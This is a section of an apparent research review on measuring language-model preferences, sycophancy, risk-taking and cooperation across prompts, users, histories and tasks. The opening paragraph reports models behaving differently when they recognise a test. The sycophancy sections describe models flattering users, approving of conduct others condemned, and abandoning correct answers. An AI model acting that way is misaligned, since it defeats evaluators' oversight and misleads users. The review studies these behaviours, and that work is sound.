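A test is also a setting, and models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it suspected a test, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), when Knecht and colleagues inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models, the models' answers changed little, if at all. However, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

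### Inconsistency, adaptation or a fixed rule

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences are well defined only in the setting where someone measured them. Their results support this as advice for reporting. They do not settle why the choices changed, and there are at least three explanations:

- **Inconsistency.** The model has no settled preference, and any change to the prompt may push its choice in an arbitrary direction.
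- **Adaptation.** The model takes account of what the job requires. A human writer might also recommend different countries in a vlog for young travelers and in a newspaper.
- **A fixed rule.** The model reliably does one thing in one setting and another in the next, such as ranking less wealthy countries higher in vlogs than elsewhere, whether or not there is a good reason for it.

Each explanation predicts something different when a researcher rewords the setting, or keeps the job and changes its audience.

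| Explanation | Same job, new wording | Same job, different audience |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The shift disappears or changes direction | The choice changes without a pattern |
| Adaptation | The shift returns | The choice changes to suit the audience |
| Fixed rule | The shift returns | The choice stays the same |

The effect of the setting does not seem to be pure inconsistency. When Trhlik and colleagues reworded the settings for Llama 3.3 70B, the vlog was still the least favorable to the North, and the neutral setting and the news article were still the most favorable. Five models from four developers also shifted in the same direction, which would be unlikely if their reactions were arbitrary.

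Adaptation is harder to test with these data because the experiment did not vary the audience separately from the job. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in preference from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. A researcher could ask for one news article for readers in Nigeria and another for readers in Switzerland, or state that the readers have no preference. If the model's choices follow these instructions, adaptation is the better explanation.

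Adaptation to the reader cannot explain every shift, however, because 16 of the 50 comparisons on life expectancy also showed a significant shift, and the correct answers to those are the same for every reader. If a model gives different answers about the same pair of countries in two settings, at least one answer is wrong. Adding a few factual questions to a test of preferences is therefore an easy way to detect shifts that a change of audience cannot justify.

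Irrelevant anecdotes should serve the same purpose, but models may treat them as relevant. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and affected the user's decision. The model was predicting what a person would do, but the researchers wanted its judgment of what was right. A prompt should make clear whether the model is supposed to predict a person's choice or judge which choice is right.

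A model's choices may follow a pattern even when they contradict one another within a single setting. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to choose between two options, which were jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities or radioactive isotopes. The models' choices formed more cycles than random variation around one ranking could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

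The researchers propose that a model switches between several rankings, each coherent on its own. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. But some models also needed several rankings for the populations of cities, where differences in values can't be the reason, so the mixture may describe alternative guesses as well as alternative preferences. Combining the two methods could show whether the ranking a model uses depends on the setting. If each ranking dominates in a particular setting and does so again in new runs, the model is following a rule that depends on the setting. If the rankings alternate unpredictably within every setting, knowing the setting won't help predict the next choice.

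Different actions can also express one tendency. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, draw on Gordon Allport's idea that an agreeable person may offer comfort in one situation and a compromise in another. They found features linked to personality traits inside an 8-billion-parameter model. Strengthening or weakening a feature shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across many situations. This shows that one internal feature can influence varied behavior, but not that the feature stays at a steady level when nobody adjusts it.

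The idea also makes it easy to explain away any result, because researchers can describe almost any two actions as expressions of the same tendency. They can prevent this by writing down, before the test, which action would express the tendency in each setting. They should then check the predictions on jobs and questions they didn't use to form the rule.

A rule that passes such a check may still be common to every model. For example, all five models shifted toward Southern countries in vlogs, although Llama 3.3 70B still ranked Northern countries higher there. In the analysis of emotions and personality traits, interaction accounted for 19.8% of the variance, so reactions that distinguish one model from the others could account for at most that much. Repeating the analysis with a hundred new topics would show how much of that 19.8% persists.

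## Measuring sycophancy with different users and conversations

Users can change a model's answer without changing the task, for example by stating an opinion, sounding upset or having already talked with the model for two weeks. Such influences are usually a nuisance in tests of other tendencies, but a test of sycophancy has to vary them on purpose, because an answer is sycophantic when it depends on what the user thinks or wants to hear.

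### Four forms of sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviors count. For example, they broadly agreed that open flattery is sycophancy, but not that softened criticism is.

Most tests measure one of four behaviors.

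| Form | Typical test | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a correct answer | The user objects to the model's answer | The model switches to a wrong answer |
| Approving of conduct | The user describes a conflict in which other people blamed the user | The reply does not suggest that the user did anything wrong |
| Accepting an assumption | The user makes a false or unsupported claim, such as that a quiet friend must be angry | The model agrees or leaves the claim unchallenged |
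| Mirroring an outlook | The user asks about politics after conversations that reveal the user's views | The explanation leans toward those views |

The first form is the easiest to score, and 44 of the 70 papers studied it.

Sycophancy can also take the form of excessive praise, even when the model doesn't agree with the user. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared the praise in each reply with what the user's contribution deserved, given the user's expected ability. By this standard, congratulating an engineer on simple arithmetic was excessive, though the same praise was appropriate for a five-year-old. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. A single rate of excessive praise would therefore depend mostly on the mix of subjects in the test.

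### Whether one form predicts another

If all these behaviors came from one tendency, a model that scored high on one test would usually score high on the others. There is little evidence on this, but most of it suggests that several tendencies are involved.

*Syco-bench* gave the same models four tests: siding with the user over a friend, shifting toward the user's position, favoring ideas attributed to the user, and playing along with delusions. The models differed substantially on each test, but the correlations between tests were generally weak. Unreliable scores are one possible explanation for the weak correlations.

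Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures how often models change their answers when the user disagrees, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures approval and other ways of protecting the user's self-image. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *SycEval* compared only three models, and their rates all lay between 56.7% and 62.5%.

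Researchers have also been able to adjust sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently by intervening on a model's internal representations, according to Ye and colleagues.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) did find positive correlations between three aspects of sycophancy. People rated chatbot conversations for uncritical agreement, eagerness to please and excitement, and these ratings correlated at 0.27 to 0.62. But the correlations are across conversations, not models. The researchers had also told the chatbot to flatter in some conversations and to challenge the user in others, which would tend to move all three ratings together.

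For now, a claim that a model is sycophantic should name the form.

### Two weeks of earlier conversation

Most tests of sycophancy start from an empty conversation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each.

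To measure whether models approve of users' conduct, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was in the wrong. In all ten, readers had blamed the person asking. Five models then answered a version of "Was I wrong?" with no earlier conversation, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the user that a model had extracted from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of them.

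| Model | No context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |

The changes are in percentage points. Both the level of sycophancy and the models' ranking changed. If the nonsignificant changes count as zero, Gemini rises from the lowest rate of the five to about 75% with a memory profile, second only to GPT 4.1 Mini. On the same assumption, Kendall's W between the ranking without context and the ranking with memory profiles is 0.55, and chance alone would give 0.5. With real conversations instead of memory profiles, it is 0.8. These figures are rough because there are only five models and the changes come from a regression that also allowed for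 each user's gender and politics.

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain part of their effect. Part of the effect of real conversations may also be unrelated to the user. Jain and colleagues found that synthetic conversations of the same length, but with no personal details, raised approval by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures need extra caution because it responded with gibberish to 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, which the researchers had to exclude.

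By contrast, context alone made no significant difference to mirroring in either of the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. For each of ten political topics, the students read one explanation that a model had written with their conversations as context and one that it had written without them. They rated each explanation on a four-point scale, from very dissimilar to very similar to their own views. Ratings rose only where the model could infer the student's politics. They were a quarter to half a point higher when the inference was very accurate than when the model could infer nothing.

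A history can therefore increase one form of sycophancy and leave another unchanged. The level of mirroring depended on what the history revealed. Two models are too few to draw conclusions about rankings. Students weren't randomly assigned to reveal their politics, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

### Confidence, distress and requests for reassurance

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) kept each case the same and changed how the user presented it. Nine open models received eight versions of every case. One version was neutral, and in others the user sounded certain, hedged, asked for reassurance, expressed distress or said that other people agreed. The cases came from ELEPHANT and covered open-ended advice, conduct that Reddit readers had condemned, and statements that rest on unsupported assumptions.

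The table shows how three of the additions changed the sycophancy rate from its neutral level, in percentage points, on a subset of the cases.

| Addition | Agreeing with unsupported statements | Approving of condemned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Request for reassurance | +22.4 | +15.3 |
| Distress | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| Request for independent judgment | −19.6 | −4.2 |

The effects of reassurance and independent judgment kept their direction when the researchers reworded the prompts, but the effect of distress on unsupported statements did not. The comparison is flawed because the neutral version presented a bare statement, while the reassurance version ("I really need reassurance that I am right about this") also made clear that the user believed it. Some of the 22 points may come from that belief. The distress version said only that the user was upset, which may be why it had so little effect.

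Huang and colleagues also score each model's sensitivity. For each case, they count the pairs of versions in which one reply is sycophantic and the other is not, and divide by the total number of pairs. Eight versions form 28 pairs, so if one reply differs from the other seven in whether it is sycophantic, the score is 7/28 = 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on unsupported statements, close to the score for one differing reply in eight.

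Sensitivity did not simply follow the neutral rate. On open-ended advice, some models approved of nearly everything in every version, so they had a high rate and low sensitivity. A model that already approves 95% of the time has little room to become more approving, so low sensitivity is not necessarily a good sign. The models' rates clearly changed between versions in this study. Their unequal sensitivity suggests that their ranking may have changed too, but Huang and colleagues did not calculate agreement between the rankings.

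*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) did calculate it, for 106 models. The questions concerned 20 everyday decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The user asked each question neutrally, with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), or with a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"), and the models had to answer "yes" or "no". The user also asked each question about the other option, so that a model's preference between the two canceled out. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers.

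| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Luna or Willow: is Luna the better choice? | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Models agreed more with the tentative user in all three wordings. This may be partly because a user who says "maybe" makes a weaker claim, and a model can sensibly accept that either name might be better.

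With the first wording, older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" and newer ones less. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer models seem to resist that phrasing but still follow the user's preference. When users said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A "no" may also be a refusal to choose, which the scoring can't distinguish from disagreement.

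The size of the effect depends heavily on the wording of the neutral question. Under "right?", Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell by 19 points in the first wording, 2 in the second and 51 in the third. Its neutral rates were 24%, 2% and 59%, so in the second wording the rate could fall by only about 2 points.

The ranking was more stable than the level, but it also changed. Models' reactions to "right?" in the first wording correlated at 0.79 with those in the second and 0.56 with those in the third. Repeating the first wording gave a rank correlation of 0.93, so chance explains little of the drop to 0.56. Reactions to "right?" and to "I've settled on Luna" correlated at only 0.29, although both reveal the same preference. Parikh's description of a model's place in the ranking as a property of the model is fair for tag questions, but the 0.29 correlation is too low to extend it to sycophancy in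 general.

### A description of the user

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a short description of an invented user, with details such as age, education and personality. A judge model compared each personalized reply with a generic reply to the same prompt. If the description made no difference, the personalized reply would be more validating in 50% of pairs.

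| Task | Measure | Pairs in which the personalized reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Accepting the user's view of the problem | 26.8% |
| Judging conduct | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Judging conduct | Accepting the user's view of the problem | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

With personalization, models gave warmer advice but were more likely to question how the user saw the problem. They also conceded more in debates. In a control on one model, Qwen3 235B, replacing the description with neutral text removed the difference in openness, so the extra length had not caused it.

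Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, as an adviser in one case and a peer in the other. The experiment cannot establish this, because the advice and debate tasks also used different questions and measures. A better test would have a model discuss the same topic in both roles.

The design shows that the level of sycophancy changed, but not by how much, or how sycophantic any model was before or after. A model whose personalized replies win 75% of comparisons may have changed by a trivial amount each time. The percentages therefore can't show whether the ranking of models changed.

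Kelley and Riedl found that personalization had no significant effect on how any of their nine models assigned blame, whereas the memory profiles of Jain and colleagues greatly increased approval in three of five models. Both studies used conflicts from the same Reddit forum, but their models, scoring and prompts differed. Jain and colleagues instructed the models to personalize, which is a likely cause of the larger effect, since Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the description of the user. Running the memory profiles with and without that instruction would show whether it caused the difference.

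Longer arguments gave a similar result. Qwen3 235B increasingly abandoned its position over ten rounds of debate. Describing the opponent to the model made no significant difference, but the model gave in more often when the opponent argued from personal experience. That may not be pure sycophancy, because personal experience can be relevant evidence.

### Building a fair test

A fair test presents each case in three versions that differ only in whether the user is neutral, favors answer A, or favors answer B. Suppose a model gives these results.

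| Version | Model chooses A |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% |
| User favors A | 90% |
| User favors B | 50% |

Testing only users who favor A would show a shift of 10 points, while testing only users who favor B would show a shift of 30. The average pull toward the user is (90 − 50) / 2 = 20 points. This average does not use the neutral rate, so it avoids the problem that made Claude Haiku 4.5's scores so variable. The neutral version is still useful because it shows how the model answers when the user favors neither option.

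Testing models with users who hold opposite opinions also helps measure sycophancy when no answer is correct. *ELEPHANT* presented moral conflicts from either side and found that models affirmed whichever side the user took. The two judgments conflict, which shows the problem even to a reader who doesn't trust Reddit users' verdict.

A model may also shift toward an answer just because the prompt mentions it. One remedy is to attribute the opposite answer to someone else, so that the prompt mentions both. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026), the user and a friend bet on different answers to a factual question. Swapping who holds which answer then isolates how much the model favors an answer because it is the user's. The order of the two answers also needs to be swapped.

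SycEval reported more sycophancy when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterward. But at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named an answer, which could have contributed to the difference. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* added late objections that named an answer and found that naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, early objections had less effect than late ones in three of five comparisons.

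The position of a formatting instruction also affected caving. When an instruction to reply with a single letter was moved from the user's objection to the original question, caving rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5 3B and fell by 7.8 points in Qwen3 4B, on the same questions. The fall was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two models' changes was. How two models rank on a benchmark with one fixed template could therefore depend on where the template puts an instruction.

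Agreement is not a fault when the user is right. SycEval labeled 58% of its cases sycophantic, but in three-quarters of these the model had changed its answer to a correct one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids counting ignorance as sycophancy by scoring only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. But a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this measure. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures both whether a model resists wrong suggestions and whether it accepts correct ones.

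*Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports how often each model followed a user who named an answer, and these results illustrate why a report should include both rates.

| Model | User wrong, model had been right | User right, model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0% | 42.4% |

Qwen3 4B almost never gave up a correct answer but accepted many corrections. A single combined rate would hide this difference and would also depend on the share of questions the model initially got wrong.

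Finally, the test needs several conversation histories. A reasonable set is an empty history, an unrelated conversation, one that reveals personal details but not the user's opinion, and one that reveals the opinion. The last three should be equally long. The unrelated conversation measures the effect of length, and the one with personal details shows whether knowing about the user matters even without knowing the opinion. When the history reveals the opinion, the user should not repeat it in the final question, or the test will not distinguish mirroring from a response to an open request. Memory profiles can be added as a further condition, with and without an instruction to personalize.

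Each case needs 24 prompts to cover three versions of the case, two orders of the answers and four histories. Running each prompt twice for fifty cases produces 2,400 replies per model. The researcher can then calculate each model's average pull toward the user in each history and check whether these averages and the ranking of models hold across histories.

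## Comparing risk-taking and cooperation across tasks

Someone who calls a model cautious or cooperative usually means that it would act that way in tasks with different rules, stakes and ways of answering. Changing only the user or the conversation history doesn't test this, because the model is still doing the same kind of task.

Consistency across tasks is harder to show than repeatability, because repeating a test also repeats its quirks. A model that miscalculates the odds in a card game will do so again when the game is repeated, and the error will look like a stable tendency to take risks. In another task, the error may disappear or shift the score in the opposite direction.

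A simple model makes the difference precise. Suppose that the variation in scores on any task has three sources: a general tendency (G), a tendency that appears only in that task (T) and chance (N). If each letter stands for a share of the variance, so that the three add up to 1, then

correlation between two runs of the same task = G + T

correlation between two different tasks = G

The gap between the two correlations is the part of a model's behavior that lasts but belongs to one task.

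### Risk-taking in people

In people, that gap is large. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests. There were eight behavioral tasks, including the balloon and card tasks and several kinds of lottery. Seven of the eight paid real money. Scores on different tasks correlated at only 0.08 on average. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task, people's average ranks looked almost as they would if the rankings had been random. Only some of the lottery tasks had much in common.

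Six months later, 109 of the participants retook the tests, and scores on the same task correlated at 0.46 on average between the two sessions. In the terms above, about 8% of the variation on a typical task was general, 38% was specific to the task, and 54% did not last. These shares are rough because they come from averages over very different tasks.

Noisy measurement explains only part of the disagreement. Two tasks that each correlate at 0.46 with their own repetition can correlate with each other at 0.46 at most. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.08 by this maximum gives an estimated correlation of 0.17 without the noise, which is still low.

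A later meta-analysis found somewhat better agreement. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data from 579,114 respondents and estimated an average correlation of 0.20 between behavioral measures of risk-taking. They put the reliability of such measures at just 0.25. At face value, 0.20 out of a possible 0.25 would mean that the tasks share most of what they measure reliably. But across all the risk measures in the analysis, reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in how well measures agreed, which counts against that reading. (Self-reports of risk-taking agree better with one another, though hardly at all with the tasks.)

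Human consistency is therefore a low standard for language models. If models ranked in the same order from one risk task to the next, they would be more consistent than people.

### Separating perceived danger from the decision

A person who drives fast on an icy road may like risk or may not have noticed the ice. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, designed three tasks to distinguish between these two explanations. In each task, the model rates the danger from 0 to 100 and makes a decision. The researchers sort the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5).

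- In drone navigation, the model steers a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind. The score compares moves up or down, which count as cautious corrections, with moves toward the goal.
- In medical triage, the model watches a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigns a level from 1 (needs immediate treatment) to 5 (not urgent). Treating the patient as more urgent counts as more cautious.
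- In investment, the model sees the recent prices of three assets and divides its money among them. Putting more into the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

Six models from six developers did each task 100 times under varying conditions, and 100 people did the same tasks on a screen. For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the expected decision at every level of perceived danger. The model's risk attitude is the average height of this curve.

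Suppose one model's expected decision falls in a straight line from 4 when it perceives no danger to 2 when it perceives extreme danger. Its score is 3. A second model whose expected decision falls from 5 to 3 reacts to danger just as strongly but scores 4, because it is bolder at every level. Sun and colleagues measure the steepness of the curve separately and call it risk sensitivity.

They also repeated each fixed condition 30 times to check consistency within the tasks. In the table below, the second column shows how much a model's danger ratings varied, as a percentage of their average. The third shows how often the model made its most common decision when it perceived similar danger. Both are averages over the three tasks. The last three columns rank the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

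| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Most common decision | Drone | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the models were consistent within a task, but the averages don't show some exceptions. Qwen's ratings of the same drone conditions varied by 51.6% of their average, and Grok made its most common triage decision only 66% of the time. The measure in the third column also has a weakness, because a model that chose the same category in every situation, however dangerous, would score 100%.

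### Five models that kept their order and one that did not

Sun and colleagues conclude that risk attitude is a stable property of most of the models. Their main evidence is a Kendall's W of 1.00, meaning the three rankings agree perfectly. If the rankings were random, the probability of agreement at least this strong would be 0.017 (the p-value). But this result leaves out Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

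The table contains everything needed to calculate W for all six models. The rank totals are 5 for Claude, 8 for DeepSeek, 11 for Gemini, 14 for Qwen, 17 for GPT-5.2 and 8 for Grok. Their mean is 10.5, and the squared differences from it add up to S = 97.5. With three tasks and six models,

W = 12 × 97.5 / (3² × (6³ − 6)) = 1,170 / 1,890 = 0.62

The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.017 for five models but about 0.10 for six, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A W of 0.62 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.43 between the rankings. That average combines a perfect correlation between triage and investment with a correlation of only 0.14 between the drone task and each of the other two.

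The W of 1.00 should not be the main result, because leaving out the one case that breaks a pattern makes almost any pattern look stronger. Excluding Grok would have been reasonable if the researchers had set a rule for it beforehand, such as dropping any model that was too inconsistent within tasks. Grok did have the lowest score in the third column of the table.

Still, chance is unlikely to explain the order of the other five models. If all three rankings were random, the probability that some five of the six models would keep exactly the same order is at most 216 in 518,400, or 1 in 2,400. This is only a rough guide, because this calculation was also chosen to fit a pattern that was already visible. Even though the five models keep the same order, W falls to 0.62 because Grok's reversal shifts each of them by one place.

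Five of the six models kept their order across tasks, and one reversed. Grok was cautious in triage but took the most risks of the six in the drone task, so choosing it for drone work because of its triage results would have been a mistake. Six models are too few to show how common such reversals are. With one exception in six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from less than 1% to about 64%.

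The five models' shared order may also have a cause other than their attitude to risk. All three scores depend on the model's own danger ratings, so a model that habitually gives high ratings would seem bolder on all of them. For example, two models may give a patient the same urgency level, while one rates the danger at 60 and the other at 80. The second model will seem bolder because it made the same decision despite reporting more danger.

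Response habits, such as a preference for one label, can distort tests of risk-taking. Sun's tasks avoid the labels "A" and "B" but use a rating scale instead. A simple check would be to ignore the ratings and compare the models' decisions in identical situations. If the models stayed in the same order, a rating habit could not explain that order.

Two problems specific to the drone task could explain why it disagrees with the others. First, the wind pushes the drone horizontally, so moving up or down does not correct for it, and the supposedly cautious moves may mostly be detours around walls. Second, the model rates the danger after the flight, when it has just read how many times it crashed, so a model that flies recklessly may report more danger because of its own crashes.

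Risk sensitivity was less stable than risk attitude, and the models' ranking on it changed from task to task. A model that is cautious overall in two jobs may therefore respond sharply to rising danger in one and barely in the other.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models' risk attitudes covered only a narrow part of the human range. They attribute this to training that averages over many people's preferences. However, six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if attitudes varied equally in both groups. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, so noise may have widened their range. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the 100 people kept the same ranking across the three tasks, which would be a more useful comparison. Going by Frey and colleagues' results, the people's ranking was probably much less consistent than that of the five models.

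### One set of preferences for many choices

Another test of consistency, used by economists, is to write a formula for what a decision-maker values, estimate its parameters from some choices, and check whether it predicts others. If one formula with the same parameters worked in many tasks, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting tendency than a stable ranking, because the formula would predict actual choices.

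Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for a single task. Twelve models chose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return (μ) and its standard deviation (σ), both in percent. The formula for a portfolio's value is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means the model is averse to risk, and a larger β means it gives up more return for safety. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for two small Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

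| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation | Value at β = 0.003 | Value at β = 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 15% | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| B | 12% | 30% | 8.9 | 0.5 |

A model with the lower β leans toward the riskier portfolio B, and one with the higher β leans toward A.

All twelve models were averse to risk. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the seven open models preferred one portfolio to the other. The models never favored a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles.

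In the same experiment, when the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of their probability on one label, on average. Buchanan and Foster canceled this label bias by presenting each pair both ways around. They could not cancel a second effect. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two should have made no difference, but it changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original portfolios to the other. The average score on this test corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds for Gemma 4 31B, but only about a 1.2-fold change for Llama 3.1 8B.

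These shifts rarely change which portfolio a model chooses when one is much more attractive, but they can when the two are close. A model's order of preference is therefore more stable than the strength of its preferences.

Buchanan and Foster did not test whether a model's β would predict its choices in any other task, and they warn that it may not. There is some reason for doubt, because newer models in Mikaelson and colleagues' token game came close to choosing by average value, which would mean a β near zero. However, the two studies used mostly different models, and Buchanan and Foster made theirs answer without reasoning first.

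Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared different tasks. Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) took 15 short tests of their preferences, such as dividing money with another person or giving some up to help the environment. They also played three games against a partner that followed a fixed rule that the prompt described. These were a public goods game, a game in which the players risked losing their money if they contributed too little between them, and a game in which they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

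The researchers used one formula for all of these choices:

value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × (gap between the payoffs) + e × environmental outcome

The weights m, q and e measure how strongly money, inequality and the environment affect the model's choices. The number a measures altruism, from 0 (only the model's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the partner's does). Suppose only money affects a model's choices, and it can either take 10 tokens and leave its partner nothing or give each of them 7. With a = 0.5, the first option is worth 5 and the second 7, so the model should share. With a = 0, they are worth 10 and 7, so it should take the 10 tokens.

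To avoid mistaking errors for preferences, the researchers also estimated how far ahead each model planned, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random.

Without any persona prompt, all three models' altruism was about 0.5 in the short tests and close to 0 in every game. Their concern for the environment was also lower in the games. These differences remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain them. In that round, every model earned more for itself in every game than its preferences in the tests predicted.

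The short tests may elicit generosity because they are obviously about sharing. In a game, the model has to work out the consequences of its choice, and the prompt may read more like a problem to solve. The study can't confirm this explanation, partly because it used only one wording for each game.

Predictions from one game to another were more successful. Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and error rates in one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in the others. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of an ideal planner with the preferences assigned in the prompt.

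But the researchers tested this with persona prompts, so two games can agree simply because the model follows the same instructions in both.

Even explicit instructions did not produce consistent results across games. When prompted to care only about the environment, models had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the game with a risk of loss, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the game with a shared resource. The last figure may be low partly because taking less from the resource can also raise a player's own earnings, which makes it hard to tell from the choices which goal the model is pursuing.

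So far, one set of preferences fits many choices within a single task. It has not fitted both the short tests and the games.

### Generosity, cooperation and punishment

Research on cooperation uses more games than research on risk-taking but has no common formula. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game 100 times each. The models formed four pairs, each with a model that answers directly and a version of it or closely related model that reasons first. In the public goods game, a model could contribute either all of its money or none.

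| Model | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

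The eight models rank fairly similarly on cooperativeness across the three games, but much of this agreement comes from the difference between the four models that answer directly and the other four. Kendall's W is 0.72 for all eight models, well above the 0.33 expected by chance for three rankings. Among the four that answer directly, it is only 0.20. This second figure is rough because three of those four cooperated almost every time in two of the games, so their order there depends on a few percentage points.

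The inconsistency is clearer in individual models. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half of its money in the dictator game, as much as almost any other model, but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the least of the four direct models in the dictator game but cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma. The models may differ in generosity or in what they expect the other player to do, and asking them to predict the other player's move would help distinguish these explanations.

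Willingness to punish could be another general tendency. Li and Shirado let models pay to reduce the earnings of a player who had refused to cooperate. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 games when it was the victim and in 98 when the victim was someone else. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both types of game. A punishment score for GPT-4o based on one type of game would therefore depend almost entirely on which type the researcher chose.

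A model's level of cooperation can differ even between two versions of the same game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average (72%), and GPT-4o contributed 13.7 (69%). In Li and Shirado's single-round version, DeepSeek-V3 contributed 23% of the time and GPT-4o 96%.

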